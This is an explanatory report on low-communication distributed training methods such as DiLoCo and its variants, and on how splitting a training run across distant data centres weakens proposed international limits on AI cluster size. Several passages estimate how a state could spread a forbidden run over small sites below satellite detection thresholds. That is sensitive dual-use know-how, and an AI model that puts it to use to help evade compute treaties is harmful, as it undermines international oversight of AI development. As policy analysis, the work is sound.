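# Low-communication distributed training and limits on the size of AI computing clusters

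## Limits on clusters, chip stocks and training runs, and why training needed one cluster

Low-communication distributed training lets an operator train one AI model at several separate sites, with the sites exchanging data rarely, in compressed form, or both. Several proposed international agreements would restrict the size of computing clusters. A cluster is a set of chips joined by links fast enough that they work as one machine, usually in one building or on one campus. Developers have normally trained leading models in a single large cluster, so a restriction on clusters was also a restriction on models. Training across sites weakens that connection, and the wording of a treaty depends on the technical question of how much.

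Training is the stage in which a model acquires its abilities by processing large quantities of text, images or other data. It takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Developers use specialised chips for this, and the usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

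Regulators care about the size of a training run, measured in total FLOP, because it roughly predicts performance. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), basic measures of performance improve smoothly as developers add computation, but nobody can reliably forecast from this when a particular ability will appear.

### Three quantities a treaty can limit

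A run cap limits the computation, measured in FLOP, that anyone may spend on training one model, wherever they do it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, and set the limits correspondingly low. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would prohibit a new run of that size. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also propose blocking runs above a critical threshold.

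A cluster limit is a rule that forbids clusters of connected chips above a given size, or requires their owners to register them. Size is measured in computing speed (FLOP per second) or H100-equivalents. The limit applies whatever the chips are used for. Besides capping training runs, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

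A chip-stock cap is a limit on all the AI chips that a state or company holds, wherever they are. Researchers have worked out this limit in less detail than the others. The closest definition is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which distinguishes "FLOP caps" on the operations an actor may use in a given period from "hardware caps" on the chips it may own and use. For example, a hardware cap of 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second would allow an actor five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. However, these caps apply to individual researchers and developers rather than whole states, and the paper examines whether they would slow the discovery of better algorithms.

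Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Two include caps on chip production, which restrict the growth of the world's stock, but the comparison lists no ceiling on how many chips one state may hold. Four give numerical thresholds for training runs, clusters or both: the two drafts above, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table converts speeds into H100-equivalents, counting each H100 as 10^15 FLOP per second.

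| Proposal | Run cap: prohibited above | Run cap: licence or monitoring above | Cluster limit: prohibited above | Cluster limit: licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
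| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents |

The size thresholds for prohibiting training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues concede about their own threshold.

### What happens in a training step

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in steps. At each step, the chips run the model on a portion of the training data, called a batch, to predict, for instance, the next word at every point in a text. They compare the predictions with the real words and compute the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the error would change if that parameter changed. The chips then shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. A large run repeats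 this step thousands or millions of times.

Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers use data parallelism. They make several complete copies of the model, called replicas, and split each one across a group of chips, because a large model's parameters do not fit in one chip's memory. Each group computes a gradient from a different part of the batch. The groups then share their gradients, average them and apply the average, so that all the replicas finish the step with identical parameters. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one enormous chip had processed the whole batch. But no group can start the next step until the exchange is complete.

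*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses hypothetical figures to show how slow communication wastes chip time. If the chips need 4 seconds to process a batch and 1 second to exchange gradients, the exchange takes 20% of the time. If the same groups of chips are in different places and an exchange over the public Internet takes 60 seconds, only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25%, are productive. The operator then pays for sixteen times as many chip-hours as the arithmetic requires. The example illustrates why nobody trained large models this way.

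### Bandwidth, latency and the single building

How long an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before even the shortest message arrives. A lorry loaded with hard disks, for example, has high bandwidth but also high latency.

In data parallelism, bandwidth is usually the obstacle, because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. The weights of the top open models total about 1 terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). A gradient stored at the same precision is the same size, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At each training step, a 1 gigabit per second link, a good office connection, would take 8,000 seconds (more than two hours) to send it. A 10 terabit per second link would take 0.8 seconds. Both times are for a single uncompressed transfer in one direction.

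The speed of light sets a minimum latency that more spending cannot reduce. Light in glass fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. This delay is trivial compared with a 4-second training step, but it matters inside a replica, where the chips that hold the pieces of one model must pass intermediate results to each other many times per step. Each handover has to wait for the one before, so small delays add up. Engineers therefore keep each replica physically compact even when they separate the replicas from one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) quotes Google's account of training its Gemini models, which follows this pattern. Google split replicas only within blocks of 4,096 chips, and used data parallelism between blocks in different data centres.

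Few operators had a network like Google's, so most put all their chips under one roof and connected them with very fast specialised links such as NVLink and InfiniBand. Peak demand strengthened the case for a single site. In the example of 4 seconds of computing and 1 second of exchange, the links are idle four-fifths of the time but must be fast enough for the remaining fifth. That idle capacity is much harder to justify in hundreds of kilometres of fibre than in short cables and switches within a hall. An operator could also exchange gradients less often, but in its simple form this lets the replicas drift apart and produces a worse model. Later methods such as DiLoCo were designed to fix this problem.

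### How chips and time make up a run

The size of a run follows from four factors:

run size = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips deliver to training over the whole period. Breakdowns and time spent waiting for data or other chips reduce it. For example, 100,000 H100s with a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each and an assumed utilisation of 30% would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At full utilisation, they would perform 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

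An inspector would rearrange the formula to find the smallest number of chips that could complete a forbidden run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, divides the run size by chip speed and training time, and assumes perfect utilisation to avoid underestimating a cheat. By this calculation, ten H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in one year. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, would need 82, and a hypothetical run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 412,000.

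In terms of the formula, a cluster limit restricts chips times speed for chips that are joined together, and a chip-stock cap restricts the same product for all the chips one party owns. Neither restricts time, whereas a run cap restricts the whole calculation, including time.

A low limit on cluster size can restrict training compute even without a limit on how long runs last. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a cluster just within the limit set by Scher and colleagues would need more than six years to reach the 10^24 FLOP they prohibit. Even at full utilisation it would need almost two. As long as a run had to take place in one cluster, then, a low cluster limit achieved most of what a cap on training compute would, and inspectors did not have to find out what the small clusters were computing.

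### Why governance proposals relied on large clusters

The general case for governing AI through computing power rests on four properties set out by Sastry and colleagues. Large-scale computing is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the data centres for such clusters can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Computing power is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

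Limits are also easier to apply during training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run afterwards. Once the model exists, its owner can copy the weights, and proving to another state that no copy remains is close to impossible. Under a treaty that applies only from deployment onward, states must therefore monitor a far larger number of small machines.

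How easily a facility can be detected depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws 10 megawatts, is mostly detectable. Satellites are the main way to find it, because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility.

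Barnett writes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. This is plausible, but public evidence does not yet establish it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large and visible sites, so the 15% is a minimum.

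Sastry and colleagues also sketched a cluster limit built into the hardware. Each chip would exchange data at full speed with a pre-authorised group of other chips, and only very slowly with anything outside it. They describe such mechanisms as highly speculative. The design assumes that fast links between chips, rather than the number of chips, are what a developer cannot do without. They also warn that training spread over many data centres could undermine detectability.

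That warning concerns split runs, in which one training run uses several separate sites. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one operator coordinates the sites, from decentralised training, in which many parties contribute computers and no single operator is in control. A state trying to evade a treaty would presumably choose distributed training. In the standard example, from Scher and Thiergart, a forbidden run that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They estimate that each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which is below the size at which satellites reliably find data centres.

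Smaller limits have the same problem. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a cluster of 16 H100s would be lawful and unmonitored, but 25 such clusters running at 30% utilisation would together pass 10^24 FLOP in 100 days if linking them wasted no computation. How much a cluster limit still constrains a training run depends first on whether separate sites can exchange gradients quickly enough, or manage with fewer exchanges, and then on how much computation the operator loses by splitting the run.

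## Checking whether distant data centres can be joined by dedicated fibre

An operator with several large data centres can split a training run between them and keep the ordinary training algorithm if it connects them with enough dedicated fibre. Each site holds at least one copy of the model, and the sites average their gradients at every step, a method called synchronous training. The split does not harm the model, but the chips may wait while gradients travel between sites.

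Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) calculates how long that wait would be for a hypothetical run about a hundred times larger than any at the time. Epoch AI calls this "decentralized" training, but it is distributed training because one operator would control every site.

### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI chose its sites by looking for spare electricity. It listed gas-fired power stations in the eastern United States that stand idle much of the time, picked 23 with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre near each. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the data centres. Epoch AI doubts that these particular stations would provide that much capacity, and uses them only to indicate what the grid could offer.

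Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, or roughly nine million H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI assumed the operator would use this computation to train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The time between exchanges depends on the batch size. A larger batch means fewer steps and so fewer exchanges, but above the critical batch size, extra data hardly improves each step. Bergsma and colleagues hold that the critical batch size rises with roughly the square root of the amount of training data, and Epoch AI extrapolated from their work to get 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps (2,000 trillion tokens divided by 1.1 billion). To finish in 100 days, each step must take about 4.8 seconds.

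Epoch AI allowed the exchange to take 5% of the step, or about 250 milliseconds. If the chips were idle during the exchange, the 100-day run would last 105 days.

The sites would exchange gradients by a method called a ring all-reduce. Each site cuts its gradient into 23 pieces and passes them to its neighbours, which add their own values and pass the sums on until every site has the complete total. Each link carries about one gradient's worth of data in each direction, however many sites there are. Two delays make up the length of the exchange:

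- Propagation: light takes 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km of fibre. Switches add less than a millisecond in total.
- Transmission: 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits). A link of 6 petabits per second sends this in about 190 milliseconds.

The total delay is about 215 milliseconds, which is within the limit. Distance accounts for only a ninth of it. Most of it comes from the size of the gradient, and the operator can reduce that part by buying more fibre.

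The batch size is the weakest assumption. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens, about a seventeenth of Epoch AI's figure. If the hypothetical run were limited to batches of that size, each step would have to take 270 milliseconds, and a 215-millisecond exchange would nearly double the length of the run. The operator could avoid some of the delay by sending gradients for the model's last layers while the chips were still computing the rest, which Epoch AI did not account for. Nobody has published a run at this scale that would settle which batch size is right.

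### What the fibre would cost

Epoch AI estimates that burying fibre costs about $53,000 per kilometre. One pair of fibres carries 51.2 terabits per second, so a 6-petabit link needs about 120 pairs, which cost another $6,700 per kilometre. The whole ring would cost $290 million, and switches at the 23 sites would add $120 million, for a total of $410 million.

Epoch AI compares this with $90 billion for constructing the data centres. Its main text quotes a price of about $12 million per megawatt, which seems to imply $120 billion for 10 gigawatts. The notes give the price as $11.7 million and apply it to the power used by computing equipment, while the 10 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. Dividing by the overhead factor of 1.35 leaves 7.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, which would cost $87 billion. The notes use 7.7 gigawatts, apparently by mistake, which gives the $90 billion.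 The $410 million is less than half a percent of either total.

However, the network budget is too low because it does not itemise optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. Each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, so a 6-petabit-per-second link needs 7,500 at each end, and the whole ring needs 345,000. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times the rest of the network. That is still only about 4% of the construction cost, which excludes a further $150 billion for chips. Epoch AI's claim of less than 1% may therefore be wrong, but its conclusion that the network is affordable still holds.

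Construction time may be a larger obstacle than money. Light signals fade with distance, and according to Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025), an engineering account of the company's network, links longer than 150 km need amplifier sites along the route. Epoch AI's 23 links average more than 200 km, so some would need these sites. With hundreds of fibre pairs to amplify, the sites would be large and would need planning permits and time to build. Epoch AI expects amplifiers to add less than $5 million, but this estimate does not account for delay.

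### What companies have done and built

Google has trained models synchronously across data centres since its first Gemini generation. It does this by joining blocks of TPUs, its own AI chips, and the size of each block grew from 4,096 chips in *Gemini* (2023) to 8,960 in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The distances between the data centres are uncertain. Epoch AI calls those used for Gemini 2.5 "nearby", but says in a note that it only suspects this, and guesses that they were two to four neighbouring buildings. Google's runs are good evidence that synchronous training across data centres works at full scale, but weak evidence that it works over long distances.

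Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google's newest network can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several sites as one training cluster. Both are Google executives announcing a product, and they report no training run of that size.

The best long-distance measurement comes from Nvidia, which reported in 2025 that it had trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, and then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept over 96% of the single site's throughput, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. Nvidia limited the traffic between the cities by summing the gradients within each site and exchanging only the sums. It also sent these sums in small pieces while the chips kept computing.

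A round trip between the two Nvidia sites took 21 milliseconds. Light in a straight fibre of that length would need 10, so the real route was longer or the equipment added delay. If the propagation delay in Epoch AI's ring were longer by the same ratio, it would double to 48 milliseconds and the whole exchange would take about 240, just inside the limit of 250. Nvidia's account leaves out the capacity of the link, so a treaty drafter cannot use it to work out how much fibre such a run needs. The test was also thousands of times smaller than Epoch AI's design, with 1,536 chips at each site.

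Developers no longer have to write this software themselves, because Nvidia has added communication between data centres to NCCL, its standard library for exchanging data among chips. Nvidia aims for existing training programs to need very few changes.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network that the company has built to join its "Fairwater" data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to each other and to older sites. The two Fairwater sites are roughly 1,100 km apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager says that several sites will support a single training job, and the company puts the network's dedicated fibre at 120,000 miles (about 190,000 km). Neither Microsoft announcement names a model trained across both sites. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, a page updated in July 2026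 that relies partly on satellite images, dates the opening of the first Wisconsin building to April 2026, so a joint run by the two sites could not have started before then. That building has about 446,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the largest cluster that any of the proposed limits on cluster size would allow.

Microsoft's network can carry up to 400 terabits per second, according to a company executive quoted by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. Even if one pair of sites could use all of that capacity, it would be a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's design requires, and the 72-trillion-parameter gradient would take almost three seconds to send. A gradient the size of DeepSeek-V3's, with 671 billion parameters, would take less than 30 milliseconds. Lockwood also notes that OpenAI confirmed using more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5.

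Meta has planned for more than 6 petabits per second. Its *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer designed for 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of data centre regions. These links are probably shorter than the ones Epoch AI had in mind, since Meta's first deployments needed no amplifier sites, but they do show that a company will buy more capacity than the design includes. Each of Meta's fibre pairs carries 51.2 terabits per second, the same figure Epoch AI used for its costs.

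### Why firms prefer one campus, and why power pushes them apart

Epoch AI nonetheless expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to join distant ones only when they must. Each long link adds a possible point of failure, and in synchronous training one failure delays the whole run. Google Cloud warns that a single stalled machine can stop an entire job, and *Gemini 2.5* records hardware interruptions several times an hour. Splitting a run makes it harder to schedule work and save partial results. Permits are harder to get when the fibre crosses state borders. A single campus is also a safer investment because it can run any algorithm that works across separate sites, whereas a new algorithm might need far more communication than long links could carry.

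The main argument for spreading a cluster across several sites is electricity. Epoch AI quotes the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, as saying that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the American grid take more than 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and power stations for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, because several smaller customers would be easier to replace. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that data centres could draw on 76 gigawatts of unused capacity spread around the grid if they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year.

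These pressures have already affected decisions. Microsoft says it chose a site so far from Wisconsin because of the availability of land and power, and calls spreading the work "necessary". Meta writes that the clusters it wants no longer fit on its existing campuses, even with the undeveloped land next to them.

The companies' preference for one campus is weak reassurance for a treaty, because it reflects cost and convenience under present law, and a cluster limit would itself be a strong reason to split a run. However, Epoch AI's design would not evade any of the proposed cluster limits. Its smallest site, at about 300 megawatts, would hold roughly 275,000 H100-equivalents, well above the loosest proposed ceiling of 100,000. Evading the limits would take many more and much smaller sites. Epoch AI considered a network of over a thousand sites and concluded that it would need different methods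 to cope with bandwidth, delays at each site and the cost of switches. It saw little benefit in such small sites, "except perhaps for concealing them".

### The same calculation over ordinary connections

All of this depends on dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) repeats the calculation for a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, using a model like DeepSeek-V3, which needed about 235,000 training steps. If each participant sends and receives a full gradient at 32 bits per parameter at each step, one exchange moves about 43 terabits and takes about eight days. The whole run would take around 5,000 years.

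The table applies the same assumptions to faster links. It counts only the time spent transmitting data.

| Link | Capacity | One exchange | All 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 megabits per second | 8.3 days | about 5,000 years |
| Good office connection | 1 gigabit per second | 12 hours | 320 years |
| Fast business connection | 10 gigabits per second | 1.2 hours | 32 years |
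| Leased high-capacity link | 1 terabit per second | 43 seconds | 117 days |
| One modern fibre pair | 51.2 terabits per second | 0.8 seconds | 2.3 days |

A single pair of fibres equipped like Meta's would therefore add about two days to a run of this size. That is a far smaller undertaking than Epoch AI's 120 pairs. This matters for low thresholds because DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, would already exceed the strictest proposed run cap, and a state could spread a similar run over distant sites with a little dedicated fibre and no new algorithm.

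Ordinary internet connections are too slow for training a large model synchronously. Epoch AI calculates that a home connection, with ten minutes allowed for each exchange, limits a model to about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) likewise describes synchronous training as infeasible over long, low-capacity links. It proposes installing equipment in the network that copies and adds up the sites' updates on the way. Most other researchers have instead changed the training so that sites exchange data less often or send less each time.

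## Checking whether slow links are enough: how infrequent synchronisation works

An operator without dedicated fibre can let each site train alone for many steps and combine the results only occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in a 2023 paper. It adapts federated averaging, a technique for training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. With DiLoCo and later improvements, a run split between sites can use links hundreds of times slower than synchronous training needs, but the sites' copies of the model are no longer identical, and the same amount of computation may produce a slightly worse model.

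### DiLoCo step by step

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. DiLoCo uses an inner optimiser within each site and an outer optimiser across sites. Let θ be the shared parameters, M the number of replicas and H the synchronisation interval, which is the number of steps each replica takes alone. One round works as follows:

1. Every replica starts with the same parameters, θ.
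2. Each replica takes H steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. Replica m finishes with its own parameters, θₘ.
3. Each site calculates how far its replica has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. This difference is called the outer gradient and contains one number per parameter.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …) / M.
5. The outer optimiser applies the average to θ, every replica copies the result, and the next round begins.

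The outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which means that it keeps a running total, v, of past averages:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how slowly old averages fade, and η scales the size of the update. Suppose two replicas start a round with some parameter at 1.00 and finish with it at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would set the shared value to 0.92. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, the first update subtracts 0.4 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 0.06. If the average stayed at 0.08 every round, v would build up to 0.8 and each update would grow to 0.32. If the average kept changing sign, successive rounds would largely cancel out. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that persist from round to round. Douillard and colleagues also tried simple averaging and an Adam-type outer optimiser, and both performed poorly.

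If H is 1 and both optimisers are plain gradient descent, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism. Its new contributions are an H in the hundreds and a pair of optimisers that makes this work for language models.

AdamW also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. The replicas carry these over from round to round without exchanging them. Sending them with the outer gradient would triple the traffic.

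### Why the replicas drift apart

In the first step of a round, all replicas compute gradients at the same parameters, so the gradients differ only because the data do. From the second step on, each replica computes its gradient at different parameters, so the differences compound. By the end of the round, the replicas may have found different ways of reducing the error. Averaging then cancels some of their progress, and the resulting parameters differ from those a synchronised run would have reached.

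The outer step has little theory behind it. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) notes that the averaged difference is generally not the gradient of any function, although the outer optimiser treats it as a gradient. The case for DiLoCo is therefore mostly experimental.

Drift grows with H because each replica trains for longer between synchronisations. Douillard and colleagues varied H from 50 to 2,000 on a model with 150 million parameters. At H = 1,000, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. They settled on H = 500. The effect of adding replicas is harder to avoid. If the total batch stays the same size, eight replicas each get an eighth of it, which makes their gradients noisier. There are also more diverging models to combine.

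Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, compare this with a known problem in model merging, which combines several specialised versions of one model. Merging works less well with more versions, or when each trains for longer, because their changes interfere with one another. Their method, IsoLoCo, borrows a remedy from that field. It splits the combined change to each block of parameters into independent directions of different strengths, then sets every strength to the average so that a few strong directions do not dominate. In their tests, on models of up to a billion parameters and with up to 128 replicas, IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo grew as they added replicas.

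### How much bandwidth infrequent exchange saves

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters is 1.6 × 10^12 bits, or 1.6 terabits. The table shows the link speed needed to send one gradient in one direction between two sites in the time available, if each training step takes 5 seconds.

| Arrangement | Data per exchange | Time available | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
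| Exchange at every step | 1.6 terabits | 5 seconds | 320 gigabits per second |
| H = 100, chips idle during the exchange | 1.6 terabits | 25 seconds | 64 gigabits per second |
| H = 100, chips keep computing | 1.6 terabits | 500 seconds | 3.2 gigabits per second |
| H = 100, chips keep computing, 4 bits per parameter | 0.4 terabits | 500 seconds | 0.8 gigabits per second |

In the second row, the operator accepts a 5% longer run, so the exchange can take 25 seconds after every 500 seconds of computing. The original DiLoCo works this way, with all the chips idle during each exchange. The figures in the last two rows are possible only if the chips can keep computing during the exchange.

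Latency matters even less here than in synchronous training, since a signal could circle the Earth through fibre in about 0.2 seconds.

By the earlier estimate, exchanging the 32-bit gradients of a model like DeepSeek-V3 over a good office connection would take 320 years. With H = 100 and 4 bits per parameter, the total falls by a factor of 800, to about 146 days, or about 15 days over a 10 gigabit per second business connection. These times assume that the split run needs no extra steps and that such heavy compression still works at that size, which is an extrapolation from much smaller models.

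### Streaming DiLoCo: smaller bursts and less waiting

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because the sites still send the whole outer gradient at once. The link is idle for most of the interval and then becomes the bottleneck. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to reduce the peak.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronises them on separate schedules. With two fragments and H = 100, one would synchronise at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350, so each still goes 100 steps between exchanges. A 100-billion-parameter model with 108 layers has 36 fragments, so the sites send one about every three steps, and each transfer is a thirty-sixth of the size of a full-model exchange.

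They also let the replicas go on training while a fragment is in transit. The averaged fragment arrives a few steps late, by which time the local copy has moved on. The replica then blends the two:

new fragment = α × local fragment + (1 − α) × shared fragment

With α = 0 the replica discards the training it did during the delay, and with α = 1 it ignores the other sites. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues still advise limiting the delay to five steps, because longer delays saved little more time.

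Finally, they cut each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, enough for a sign and one of eight powers of two. The receiving site adds the numbers in 32-bit precision, so rounding errors do not build up in the sum.

In the 100-billion-parameter example, a 4-bit fragment is about 11 gigabits. Sending it within one 5-second step requires a link of 2.2 gigabits per second, while spreading it over three steps requires only about 0.8. These figures fit the simulation by Douillard and colleagues, in which chips training models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters stayed busy 95% of the time over links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, whereas data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The simulation covered only the links between sites, not the networks inside them.

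Douillard and colleagues also argue that larger models may need even less bandwidth, since the computing in each step grows faster than the data to exchange. That holds if the number of chips stays the same. Epoch AI instead assumes that developers use more chips for larger models so that runs do not take longer. Under its scaling assumptions, the time between exchanges shrinks as the model grows, and a model ten times larger would need roughly 50 times the bandwidth. Epoch AI's assumption is more realistic for a state racing to finish a forbidden run.

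The fragments seem to matter for stability as well as bandwidth. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, tests the overlap without the fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 steps with H = 30. Pluralis Research was promoting its own alternative, but it checked the details of the method with the inventors of Streaming DiLoCo.

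### Overlapping the whole interval

Later researchers have tried to let an exchange last as long as all H steps, so that the chips never have to wait, even on a very slow link. The simplest approach, Delayed DiLoCo, applies each average one round late. By then the replicas' parameters have changed, so the average is a correction to parameters they no longer have. In Eager DiLoCo, each replica updates its own part of the late average with its newest outer gradient. The replicas then apply slightly different updates and drift further apart.

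*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by keeping two versions of the model. While the replicas train one version for H steps, the network delivers the outer gradients they computed from the other. The sites use these to build a preview of the next shared model, and the replicas train from the preview while the rest of the outer gradients arrive. The sites then average both sets and update the main version. All the replicas start each stretch of training from identical parameters, and none has to wait if the exchange takes no longer than H steps. In tests with up to 16 replicas, LACCO produced better models than Delayed and Eager DiLoCo, but the largest model had only half a billion parameters.

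*Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, from Pluralis Research, lets sites agree only approximately. Each site exchanges data with some of the others, and repeated exchanges bring all the sites close to the average. The sites mix their full parameters during the H steps, then pause briefly to mix their outer gradients. A late or broken connection makes the mixing less accurate but does not stop the run.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: sites that do not wait for each other

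Streaming DiLoCo still runs its sites in lockstep, so if one breaks down, the others eventually have to stop for it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, removes this dependence. Each site, or learner, trains its own replica of the model continuously and never communicates with the other learners in normal operation. A central synchroniser holds the shared parameters and the outer optimiser's momentum. It only does simple arithmetic, so it can run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

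After every step, a learner reports to the synchroniser how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update of each fragment. When a fragment is due for synchronisation, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. It fetches the fragment from those learners, combines their versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. Each learner replaces its copy of the fragment when the new one arrives. The experiments used 24 fragments with H = 24, so one fragment was due at every step, and learners received each updated fragment two steps later.

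A low quorum keeps the run going but can waste work. If K is 1, the synchroniser may proceed with a single learner's update moments before the others are ready. The Google team therefore added a grace window, during which the synchroniser waits for more learners if there is time to spare:

spare time = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

τ is the permitted delay in steps. Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, τ is 2, reaching a quorum takes 3 seconds and synchronising takes 2. The synchroniser then has 5 seconds to spare and can use most of them to collect further updates without delaying training.

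Learners that run at different speeds will have done different amounts of work when the synchroniser collects their updates. It weights each one accordingly:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

If one learner takes 24 steps of a million tokens each, a second breaks down halfway and takes only 12 such steps, and a third loses half its chips and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens each, their weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The last two process the same number of tokens, but the formula gives more weight to larger batches because their gradients are less noisy.

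The synchroniser also averages the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately. An ordinary average is shorter when the gradients point in different directions. For example, the average of eight outer gradients of equal length at right angles to one another is only 35% as long as each one. According to the Google team, separate averaging made training less sensitive to the outer optimiser's settings and improved results with many learners.

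The same design lets an operator mix different types of chip. The team combined four learners on one type of Google TPU with four on another, and the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest even before the team added random delays. Waiting for all eight left chips idle, and a quorum of one without a grace window gave a clearly worse model. A quorum of one with the window kept every learner busy and matched the quality of the run that waited for all eight.

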